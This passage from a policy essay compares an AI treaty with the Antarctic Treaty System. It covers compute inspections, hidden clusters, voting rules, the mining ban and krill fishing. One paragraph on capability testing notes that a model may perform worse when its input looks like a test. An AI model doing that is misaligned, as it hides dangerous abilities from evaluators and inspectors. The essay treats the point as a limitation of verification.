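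A truthful log of one training run would not rule out a second, unlogged run, so inspectors would also compare the total chip-hours logged with the site's capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in thirty days. If its logs accounted for only 60 million, the missing 12 million would be enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 calculations, assuming the same chips as in the earlier example on training limits. That is far below the threshold, but repeated gaps would add up.

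Inspectors would visit to check that the satellite estimates, the register and the logs described the same building. They could count racks, seal power meters and talk to staff. They could also examine the wiring for signs that the site was set up for training, because training a large model needs very fast links among thousands of chips, while most work for customers needs them only within smaller groups. If inspectors gave 36 hours' notice, as they do out of courtesy in Antarctica, an operator could stop a training run and move the model's weights, but could not remove 100,000 chips.

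Finally, inspectors could test whether the finished model can, for instance, break into a well-defended network or help design a pathogen. To confirm that they had the right model, they could compare its hash with one the developer had registered. A hash is a short number calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than one that finds one, because the testers may not have found the best way to draw the ability out, and a model may perform worse when its input looks like a test.

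### A very large site and a hidden one

Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), estimated that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts of IT power, the power that goes to the computers themselves. The table compares a site of that size with a small secret cluster. It rests on four assumptions:

- each chip can perform 10^15 calculations a second and is in use 40% of the time;
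- each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network;
- the hidden cluster has 10,000 chips;
- both sites use all their chips for a single training run.

| | Site the size of Colossus 2 | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 megawatts | 15 megawatts |
| Number of chips | About 630,000 | 10,000 |
| Calculations per second | 2.5 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Time to reach 10^27 calculations | About 46 days | About 7.9 years |

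These figures are illustrative and don't describe Colossus 2, whose newer chips do more work per kilowatt. Newer chips would also speed up the hidden cluster, which would need about 2.6 years if they were three times as fast.

Nobody could hide the large site. The small one would use about as much electricity as 12,000 American homes, and its owner could put it inside a factory that already used several times that much, where satellites would probably miss it. But by itself it would take so long to break the limit that its chips would be out of date before it finished.

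The greater danger is that a government might hide several clusters, or one larger one. About 80,000 of these chips could reach the limit in a year. If factories had made ten million, a cheater would need to divert only 0.8% of them, so the register of chips would have to be very accurate, and satellites would do little to correct errors in it.

Better training methods would also help the hidden cluster. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^27 calculations would need a ninth as many, and the original cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in under eleven months. Each time the parties lowered the limit to match, they would have to watch many more data centres, including some that were too small to matter when they signed.

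### Obstacles that Antarctica did not have

Software can be copied, and an inspector can never prove that no copy exists. An Antarctic inspector who sees that a country has taken down a radar can be confident that it is gone, but a developer that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have another copy on a few hidden drives. This favours rules about chips over rules about files, because anyone using a stolen or secret model on a large scale still needs many chips. If running one copy of a very large model takes 16 chips, a cluster of 10,000 can run 625 copies at once. That may be enough for a cyberattack, so limits on hardware would reduce the danger without removing it.

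Trade secrets are harder to protect from inspectors than anything at an Antarctic station. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and relies largely on states' own reports. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors revealed it. Even after that, the United States rejected a proposal for checking compliance because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

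Inspectors can sometimes check a fact without learning everything around it, despite the pessimistic conclusion Vaynman and Volpe drew from this kind of trade-off (see the discussion of military AI). Under the New START nuclear treaty, hosts could cover the warheads on a missile so that visitors could count them without seeing their design. An AI equivalent would be a sealed computer at the data centre that repeats parts of the training run and shows inspectors only whether the results match. Both sides would examine the computer beforehand, and the weights would never leave the building. Getting two rivals to trust the same machine would be difficult, since each might fear that the other had tampered with it. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness as they see greater risk, so a serious accident might change what they would allow.

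The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for attacking computer networks. The Uppsala researchers contrast this with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, and conclude that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The contrast is a little too sharp. Chemical inspectors also visit civilian factories, because some ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, such as one in mustard gas that also goes into pen ink. There they check quantities and records, which is close to what a limit on training compute would require. AI inspectors would face the harder task of judging capabilities only if a treaty banned particular ones.

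Smuggling has already weakened control over chips. American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through other countries, and millions of chips went into use before anyone thought of an international register. A treaty joined by both governments would have an advantage over export controls, because neither would be trying to obtain chips that the other wanted to deny it. It could let owners declare smuggled chips without penalty, under a clause like the one modelled on Article IV. Chips that stayed hidden would lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appeared. The register would have to be most reliable for new chips, which come from very few factories.

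Informants may be the best protection against a secret site. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors later confirmed the violations. An AI cluster large enough to matter would need engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could talk. A treaty could offer them protection and a confidential way to contact the inspectors, though this would help less in a country where people can be jailed for talking to foreigners.

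Qualified inspectors would be scarce. Staff who inspect for the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the Uppsala researchers, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experience because it limits inspectors to seven years of service. Antarctic Treaty countries avoid the problem by borrowing diplomats, scientists and coastguard officers for a few weeks. AI companies could lend experts in the same way, but nobody would want an OpenAI engineer to inspect Anthropic or DeepSeek. Paying inspectors competitive salaries seems simpler. Two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, while 10,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $300 million.

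Access also depends on political relations and on how sensitive the site is. Russia stopped admitting American nuclear inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. It did not close its Antarctic stations to inspectors. A government gives up little by showing foreigners a remote research station, but a large data centre may run a company's most valuable product and the army's intelligence analysis. An AI treaty would need to state what happens when a host refuses an inspection. It could, for example, let the other parties treat the refusal as a breach.

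AI also changes faster than any inspection system has so far. The Uppsala researchers observe that the procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Article VII offers a partial answer because it is broad. When the parties' main concern moved from missiles to pollution, inspectors could look for different things under the same right of access. An AI treaty could similarly put the right to enter a site in its main text and leave thresholds and testing methods to a technical annex that is easier to change. The Antarctic parties changed their checklist for stations without amending the treaty, but the change still took two years, from 2008 to 2010.

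## Sharing science and earning a vote

Every Consultative Party had to agree before Antarctic inspectors could use a new checklist. Seventeen of the 29 parties earned their vote by doing research in Antarctica, so the treaty's provisions on science also affect who makes its decisions.

### Free research and shared results

Article II continues the freedom of research that scientists had during the International Geophysical Year. A Chilean biologist can take samples in the sector that Norway claims without asking Norway. Under Article III, the parties share research plans so that expeditions don't duplicate one another's work, exchange scientists between stations, and make their results "freely available". These duties apply only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so a government that holds some data back has not clearly broken the treaty.

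The exchange of scientists also had a political use, because a guest who spends the winter at a station learns far more about it than an inspector who stays for an afternoon. American and Soviet stations began hosting each other's scientists in 1957, and the practice lasted for decades.

Countries lost little by sharing most Antarctic results. Snowfall records, for example, help climate scientists everywhere and give the country that collected them almost no advantage over a rival. Mineral surveys were the main exception.

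### How a state earns a vote

Article IX sets up regular meetings at which delegates exchange information and recommend measures to their governments. A state that joins later can send voting delegates only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The founders don't have to meet this test. Belgium, a founder, kept its vote even though it had no station from 1967 to 2009.

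The treaty does not define the "substantial" research that earns a country a vote, so the countries that already have votes decide what qualifies. Poland joined in 1961 but had no vote until 1977, when it opened a station on King George Island. Uruguay, China and South Korea each gained a vote within two years of opening a station on the same island. The Netherlands gained one in 1990 without a station of its own.

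This rule gave governments a reason to pay for polar science, and it kept out states with only a passing interest. It also encouraged governments to build their own stations, because a station is the clearest evidence of substantial research. That incentive applies even to a country whose glaciologists would do better work on another country's expedition. Several countries now run separate stations on King George Island, within a few kilometres of each other. The parties could in principle withdraw the vote of a later member that stopped its research, but they have never done so.

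### One objection is enough

A Consultative Party's vote gives it a veto. The meeting adopts measures by consensus, and under Article IX a measure takes effect only when every voting state has approved it. Approval can be very slow. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex on environmental emergencies, under which an operator that failed to respond to an emergency it caused would have to pay for the response. Twenty-one years later, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the hosts in Hiroshima were still urging governments to approve the annex so that it could enter into force.

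The parties have a quicker procedure for protected areas. Once a meeting has adopted a management plan, the plan normally counts as approved after 90 days unless a Consultative Party objects or asks for more time. A government therefore can't hold up a plan by doing nothing, as it can with the annex.

More voters also make agreement harder. If each voter had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, 12 voters would reach consensus 54% of the time (0.95^12) and 29 voters 23% of the time (0.95^29). Allies tend to object together, so the real difference is probably smaller.

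### Malaysia and the "club"

Many countries without a vote saw the research requirement as restricting votes to countries that could afford Antarctic research. In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. The following year Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put the "question of Antarctica" on the Assembly's agenda. Malaysia described the Consultative Parties as an exclusive club and wanted the United Nations to manage the continent as the common heritage of mankind.

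Malaysia complained that countries too poor to run polar expeditions had no say over almost a tenth of the world's land. The treaty's parties had also just begun to negotiate rules for mining there, so there might soon be profits to share. Critics could also point out that South Africa's apartheid government had a vote, as a founder, while no other African country had one.

The Consultative Parties replied that any UN member could join the treaty, that it had kept the peace, and that replacing it would reopen the territorial disputes. From 1985 most of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica. They also made concessions. They gave India and Brazil votes in September 1983, shortly before the first UN debate, and China a vote in 1985, so three of the largest developing countries now had a stake in the system. From 1983 they let states that had joined without a vote attend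 the meetings as observers, and they began to release more of their documents.

The dispute faded in the 1990s, and the Assembly has not debated the question since 2005. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote. The parties won over or outlasted their critics without changing the research test, but the complaint about fairness has survived. *If the Antarctic Treaty System started as a special family*, published in the Lowy Institute's magazine *The Interpreter* in Australia, described the system as resting on "Cold War compromises and colonial-era assumptions".

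### What the Hiroshima meeting decided

Canada, Belarus and Turkey had all joined the treaty and done research before they failed to gain a vote in May 2026. Canada and Belarus had also asked at earlier meetings. Japan, which hosted the meeting, reported in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026) that delegates had assessed the research of all three and would continue the discussion "from a scientific perspective". The official accounts do not name the objectors. Canada supports Ukraine in its war with Russia, and Belarus is Russia's closest ally, so governments on each side had a reason to block the other side's candidate however good its research was. Turkey's failure is harder to explain this way.

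The dispute over emperor penguins was about a scientific finding. The parties' guidelines for specially protecting a species leave the assessment of its extinction risk to the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), an international body of scientists. SCAR classed the emperor penguin, which is losing the sea ice it depends on, as endangered. An overwhelming majority of the parties then wanted to specially protect it, but China and Russia opposed this, Jiji Press reported. The parties settled for using their existing powers, continuing to monitor the birds, and publicising the pressures on them from outside Antarctica.

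The meeting created two protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen others. It put off a framework for tourism, though about 120,000 tourists had visited in the 2024–25 season.

### Resilient or stalled

The tourist figure comes from The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026), an Australian commentary that calls the core of the system "rotten". Besides the failures in Hiroshima, it cites a fall in working papers, the documents in which Consultative Parties propose action. Russia submitted three in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026, while China submitted one, one and none. These numbers are too small to prove much. The United States submitted four, none and four over the same years, so the same reasoning would have suggested in 2025 that it was leaving.

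*Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* (Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas, 2025) takes the opposite view. The collection's introduction calls the treaty arguably the most successful peace agreement in modern history. One of its examples is Argentina and Chile, whose navies have run a joint Antarctic patrol for nearly three decades even though their claims overlap. But the prologue concedes that the Consultative Parties lack the resources to monitor compliance properly, and that China and Russia have repeatedly vetoed marine reserves.

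The two sides are mostly judging different parts of the system. The bans on military bases and nuclear explosions need no further decisions, and the consensus rule protects them because no majority can vote to weaken them. The same rule means that any new measure on tourism or penguins needs everyone's agreement, so the system is much better at preserving existing rules than at adding new ones.

An AI treaty would suffer more from this weakness. As training methods improve, the parties would have to keep lowering any limit on compute, and a state that wanted a looser limit could refuse. Under the World Trade Organization's dispute rules, a panel's ruling is adopted unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI treaty could address the problem in a similar way, by lowering its limit by a fixed fraction each year unless all the parties agreed to keep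 it unchanged.

### What AI researchers could exchange

Some AI research could be exchanged as freely as Antarctic data, but some would help the recipient build a more powerful system. The table shows one way to separate the two.

| Knowledge | Use to other countries | Risk in sharing it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring and statistical methods | Makes test results comparable | Very small | Publish |
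| Test questions | Lets others repeat a test | Developers may train on them, and some describe dangerous techniques | Share among official testers |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Warns others of the same fault | May reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it | Share in confidence, publish after the repair |
| Methods for drawing out a model's abilities | Shows more accurately what it can do | Also make the model more useful | Decide case by case |
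| Training methods and closed model weights | Let others build or copy the system | Directly advance capability | Withhold |

Several institutes already make distinctions of this kind. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that the British and American AI institutes should share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose, methods and limitations but leaving out details that would enable misuse or spoil the test.

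Antarctic scientists can usually publish a measurement, such as a glacier's thickness, without changing what they measured. But publishing the questions in an AI test can change the next model's score, because the model may have been trained on them. A duty to make everything "freely available" would therefore ruin some of the tests the parties were trying to share.

Methods for drawing out a model's abilities, which testers call capability elicitation, are the hardest to classify. A model may fail a task when asked in the obvious way but succeed with better instructions or software tools, so a tester who skips this step can badly underestimate the danger. But companies want the same improvements for their customers, and the American standards agency NIST calls the process "performance optimisation". Safety research as a whole presents a similar difficulty, as Blomquist and colleagues argued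 about alignment.

### Networks, panels and summits in 2026

The closest thing to a scientific exchange between governments is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was formed in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

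Its members have run tests together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one exercise in which they checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In a later exercise, they tested AI agents, focusing on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Some pairs of countries have gone further. A 2024 *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* promised staff secondments and shared computing resources, much like the exchange of scientists in Article III.

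In July 2026 the network completed its first good-practice guide for outside organisations that test AI, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the guide, testers who want to compare models must score the answers in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same instructions depends on what they want to know. Suppose a model passes 40% of a set of hacking tasks with standard instructions, and 70% after a tester has spent a week improving the instructions. Both results may be accurate, but a treaty that restricted models scoring above 50% would have to specify which one counted.

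The guide covers only a small part of what a treaty would need. It deals mainly with automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of how a model tends to behave, the kind of test that matters most to people who fear losing control of AI. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST (2026) announced that the American institute would also use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

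The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership but a different job. Its forty members include the co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa. Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel's first assessment on 1 July 2026 and sent it to every government, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned AI could cause catastrophic harm. Like the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), the panel can tell governments about a danger but cannot make them act.

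Governments discussed these questions in Geneva the following week, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries there had never joined any discussion on AI. Costa Rica proposed a modest set of tasks to complete before the 2027 dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would agree on common terms and risk categories, make their incident reports compatible and develop tests in several languages. Later they might recognise one another's tests and audits, as they already do for many manufactured goods.

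Guterres took up several of these ideas at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He argued that comparable evaluations, shared terms and lessons from serious incidents would help countries work together (Tan, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* [Guterres Calls for a Multilateral Framework for AI Risk Management], 2026). He wanted the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

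The framework would not be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Amandeep Singh Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. Even so, comparable tests would be useful before any treaty exists. If American and Chinese testers measured the same model and got very different results, neither government could rely on the other's assurance that a system was safe.

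The two governments might have to start on this by themselves, since the network excludes China. They began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

### A vote for building AI

An AI treaty that copied Article IX would give a vote to every state that did substantial AI research. If "substantial" meant training advanced models, the United States and China would qualify immediately and very few others could follow. The 100,000 chips in the earlier training example would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, not counting the buildings, electricity and engineers.

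A country that built a large data centre to earn a vote would then have every reason to use it. An unnecessary station in Antarctica wastes money and damages a small piece of ground, but an unnecessary AI programme adds another competitor to the race, so the treaty would be rewarding the activity it was meant to slow down.

Malaysia's complaint would also be stronger against an AI treaty. Almost nobody lives in Antarctica, and although melting ice there can flood distant coasts, the Consultative Parties cannot do much about that at their meetings. The members of an AI treaty would decide how much danger to accept on behalf of people everywhere, many of whom live in countries with little protection of their own. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. At Bridgetown, Prime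 Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados complained that small states often have no chance to influence rules that affect them. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency.

Making states earn a vote still has some merit. A government that has paid for research has experts who understand the subject and a reason to care whether the agreement survives. If all the UN's members had a veto over technical standards for AI, they would probably agree on very few.

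### Votes for safety work

A better test would reward work that makes the treaty function. A state could qualify by running a competent testing institute, investigating incidents, or repeating other countries' evaluations to check the results. Such work would cost far less than training an advanced model, and smaller countries would have an advantage in some of it. According to the UN panel, models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and speakers of those languages are best placed to test the models in them. Kenya, which is not a major AI developer, already belongs to the testing network.

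The treaty would have to define this work carefully. Developers could relabel ordinary research as safety research, particularly when it improves both safety and capabilities. Counting publications would be useless, because AI systems can now write papers with little effort. A short list of specific tasks would be harder to abuse. It could require, for example, a minimum number of evaluations that another country's institute had reproduced. The existing voters should not make the final decision, because a country in Canada's position could then do all the work and still have no vote. An independent panel could apply published criteria instead, and its decision would stand unless a large majority overturned it.

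Giving votes to states that host inspections would again favour the United States and China, because only states with large data centres would have much to show inspectors. It might also tempt other states to build a site in order to qualify. Admitting inspectors works better as a condition for keeping a vote, modelled on the words "during such time as" in Article IX. A state could vote only while it admitted inspectors. States without large sites could meet the condition by providing inspectors or by hosting the neutral laboratory where inspectors check training records.

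Unlike the Antarctic rule, this condition would have to apply to the founders, because they would probably include the countries whose data centres matter most. The founders would resist it. Suspending a powerful state's vote would hurt that state only if the other members could then make decisions it cared about, such as changing the training limit or choosing which sites to inspect.

If every earned vote were also a veto, however, rewarding safety work would increase the number of governments able to block a decision. The treaty could instead let states cast these votes in a technical committee that decides by a two-thirds majority and has authority over testing methods, incident reports and the inspection schedule. Changes to the basic prohibitions could still require the consent of every state with large amounts of compute. A country such as Kenya or Barbados would then have a vote on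 how the parties measure danger but could not stop the United States and China from agreeing on a limit.

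## Giving up mineral wealth

A limit on AI training would require companies and governments to give up a great deal of money. The Antarctic parties faced a milder form of this problem over minerals. The 1959 treaty has no provision on mining, and for about ten years nobody saw a need for one, because the continent seemed too cold and remote to mine.

### From oil inquiries to a licensing scheme

According to *Summary, Issues, and Options*, the opening chapter of a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), companies were asking several governments about prospecting for oil off Antarctica as early as 1969. The jump in oil prices in 1973 and scientific drilling in the Ross Sea increased the companies' interest. The governments had no agreed way to respond and feared that letting their own companies prospect would upset the treaty. In 1977 the Consultative Parties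 urged voluntary restraint while they worked on rules, and in 1981 they decided to negotiate a convention.

The treaty parties wanted an agreement on mining before anyone found valuable minerals. Once a rich deposit turned up, the state that claimed the land would have much more to lose by compromising, and others might rush to mine without regulation.

On 2 June 1988, 33 countries finished negotiating the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. It would have neither promoted mining nor banned it. A company that wanted to mine would have needed a state to sponsor it and would have gone through several stages:

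1. The company could prospect under the supervision of its sponsoring state.
2. A commission, which would have had 22 members at the time, had to agree by consensus to open an area for a particular mineral.
3. A committee for that area then set detailed requirements. It would have four claimant states and six others, always including the United States, the Soviet Union and any state that claimed the area.
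4. The company needed an exploration permit from two-thirds of the committee, including a majority of the claimants and a majority of the others. In a committee of ten, that meant seven votes, with at least three from claimants and four from the rest.
5. The company submitted a full plan for development, which the committee could ask it to change.

Exploration could not start until the parties had also agreed on who would pay for environmental damage. OTA found the convention weighted towards restricting mining and recommended that the United States ratify it.

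### Australia and France refuse

Nine countries could each prevent the convention from entering into force: the United States, the Soviet Union and the seven claimants. Australia used this power on 22 May 1989, when its government announced that it would not sign and would seek a complete ban on mining (Hawke, Evans and Richardson, *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, 1989). The government conceded that the convention was "very much better than no protective regime of any kind", so it was risking a sure improvement for a larger one it might not get. Bob Hawke, the prime minister, had gone against officials' advice, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. France joined the Australian initiative in August.

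Public opinion was also turning against Antarctic mining. Early in 1989 the Argentine ship Bahía Paraíso spilled oil off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled far more in Alaska. A petition against Antarctic mining, organised by the Cousteau Society and ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, gained 1.5 million signatures in less than a year, according to ASOC's *World Park Antarctica*. Australia may have had economic motives too. Its Treasury objected to the convention over revenue and subsidies, and an article in the French *Encyclopédie de l'environnement* suggests that Australia may have feared competition for its own mines.

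New Zealand, which had championed the convention, was "appalled", according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. OTA thought a ban had "no chance of success" unless every state that wanted access to the minerals changed its policy. The United States was one of those states, and by July 1990 it was calling for a protocol on environmental protection. The parties negotiated one in less than a year and adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991.

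Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, had meanwhile argued that a licensing scheme would bring mining closer. In *Protecting Antarctica*, Evans (1990) pointed out that the convention gave companies secure title to what they found and let them keep their prospecting results confidential. OTA supported the convention but partly agreed with him, since it expected the unclear legal status of Antarctic minerals to deter investors. Licences for advanced AI could have the same effect, because a developer with a licence can raise money more easily by assuring investors that the government will let the project go ahead.

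### The ban does not expire in 2048

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually known as the Madrid Protocol, bans mining in one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

The exception for research leaves some room for argument, because geologists use many of the same techniques as prospectors. Evans relied on the fact that scientists must share their results. Campaigners in Cape Town were less trusting, and in January 2023 they protested against the arrival of the Karpinsky, a Russian survey ship (Daily Maverick, 2024). Evan Bloom, a former head of the US delegation to the treaty meetings, writes in Werner and colleagues' collection that such concerns have occasionally arisen but that there has been no indication of a breach.

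Many people believe that the ban ends in 2048. The Australian government's Antarctic programme calls this a common misconception in *The Madrid Protocol*. The date comes from Article 25, which lets any Consultative Party call a review conference once the Protocol has been in force for fifty years. It entered into force on 14 January 1998. Until 2048 the parties can change the ban only by unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties. After that, a review conference could change it by a different procedure:

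- A majority of all the parties would have to adopt the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
- Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties would have to ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group.
- The change would have to include binding rules for deciding whether any mining was acceptable, and those rules would have to protect every state's position on territorial claims.

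Ratification by all 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 is the stricter condition, since three-quarters of today's 29 parties would be only 22. Australia or France could therefore still block mining on its own. Only Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, which gained their votes after 1991, would lose their individual vetoes. The prologue to the Werner collection describes the majority needed at the conference but omits the ratification by all 26, which makes the ban look weaker than it is.

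Article 25 includes a way to withdraw, which the United States wanted before it would accept the ban. If a change adopted by a review conference has not entered into force within three years, any party may withdraw from the Protocol on two years' notice. A state could leave by this route in 2053 at the earliest, and only if at least 20 of the 1991 group had first voted for a mining regime.

The parties have shown no sign of wanting one. In 2016 they adopted a resolution stating that the Protocol does not expire in 2048, as the Australian programme reports in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. In Helsinki in 2023 they adopted another, which three-quarters of the Consultative Parties had co-sponsored.

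### Whether anyone gave up anything valuable

The mining ban tests an obvious objection to using Antarctica as a model for AI, which is that the treaty worked only because nobody was giving up anything valuable.

Much of the evidence supports the objection. Nobody had opened a mine in Antarctica, and OTA knew of no deposit worth exploiting. The continent has coal and iron ore, but both are plentiful in places easier to reach. OTA expected no oil production for about thirty years, if ever. A field would be worth developing only if it held at least 500 million barrels and the world oil price at least doubled. Evans used these facts to argue for the ban, asking "why not accept an outright ban?" when mining was unlikely for a long time anyway.

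Such a distant prospect is worth little. As a rough example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an oil field exists, and that it would bring in $10 billion of profit thirty years from now. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, the prospect is worth about $57 million today (0.1 × $10 billion ÷ 1.1^30), which a government can give up without much difficulty.

The parties spent years negotiating a scheme to license mining, then dropped it and agreed to forbid mining instead. They had thought a discovery likely enough to want rules for it, and the United States had listed the chance for its companies to develop Antarctic resources among its four main interests there.

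The ban also held when oil became more valuable. From 2011 to 2014, the inflation-adjusted price stayed well above twice its 1989 level, and no party asked for mining. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price was only one of OTA's conditions and nobody had found a suitable field.

The objection is therefore partly right. The parties gave up possible future income, which some of them had taken seriously, but no company had to close a business and no government lost existing revenue. Fishing in the Southern Ocean shows how the same system works when people already make money from the activity.

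### The fishing regime

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages this fishing under the 1980 convention. Its 27 members (26 states and the European Union) also decide by consensus. The main catches are toothfish, a valuable table fish, and krill. Krill are small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat, and companies sell them mostly as feed for fish farms. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) reports that companies are also interested in krill's genetic material.

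Bloom credits CCAMLR with catch limits that mostly follow scientific advice and with largely effective action against illegal fishing. Its members have found it much harder to agree on marine reserves, where CCAMLR restricts or forbids fishing for the long term. They committed to a network of reserves in 2002 but have created only two.

They agreed on the first, south of the South Orkney Islands, in a single meeting in 2009. Nobody was known to have fished there and nobody planned to. The second, in the Ross Sea, took five years of negotiation and became the largest marine reserve in the world. Bloom led the American team, and his account shows what the agreement cost:

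- The United States and New Zealand cut the area they had proposed by about 40%.
- They left out the central part of the Ross Sea, where most of the commercial toothfish fishing takes place.
- The commission opened some areas outside the reserve that it had previously closed to fishing.
- China obtained a zone for krill research, and Russia obtained changes to the fishing allowed in another research zone.
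- The reserve lasts 35 years, although most members wanted it to be permanent, and the commission can extend it in 2052 only by consensus.

China dropped its opposition a few weeks after President Obama raised the reserve with Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2015. Bloom suspects the conversation caused the change but cannot be sure.

The members have created no reserve since 2016. Their latest talks ended in Hobart on 30 October 2026 without new reserves or revised rules for krill (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). Argentina and Chile have proposed a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula. Together with the other proposed reserves, it would protect 26% of the Southern Ocean, according to Heath (2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*).

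The members have also lost a rule that spread the krill catch over several areas, so that ships could not take it all from the places where penguins and whales feed. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the rule expired in late 2024, and that China and Russia blocked its renewal. In 2026 the fleet reached the overall catch limit on 12 August, and the fishery had to close more than three months early for the second year running.

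Mostly the same governments decide on mining and fishing, under the same consensus rule, so the contrast between the two is fairly good evidence that restraint is harder when a resource already produces income. Part of the deadlock also comes from relations among the members, which have worsened since 2016, especially because of the war in Ukraine.

The default when parties fail to agree also matters. No one was mining Antarctica in 1989, so Australia's refusal to sign helped keep it that way. Under CCAMLR, fishing continues unless the members agree to restrict it, so a veto protects the fishing fleet. The krill rule was even easier to defeat, because its opponents only had to wait for it to expire. A limit in an AI treaty should therefore have no expiry date.

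The overall krill limit, by contrast, has survived. The members set it at 620,000 tonnes a year in 1991, and for decades the fleet caught much less. When the fleet reached the limit in 2025, the fishery closed. A cap can restrain a profitable industry, and it is probably easier to agree on one long before the industry reaches it.

### How much money depends on AI

AI companies are much further along than Antarctic miners ever were. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the capital spending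 that four of the five plan for 2026 alone:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

Together these plans come to as much as $740 billion, or about $84 million an hour. In 1989 the US Geological Survey estimated that a general survey of Antarctica's mineral potential would cost $250 million over ten years. At that hourly rate, the four companies would spend $250 million in about three hours, before adjusting for inflation.

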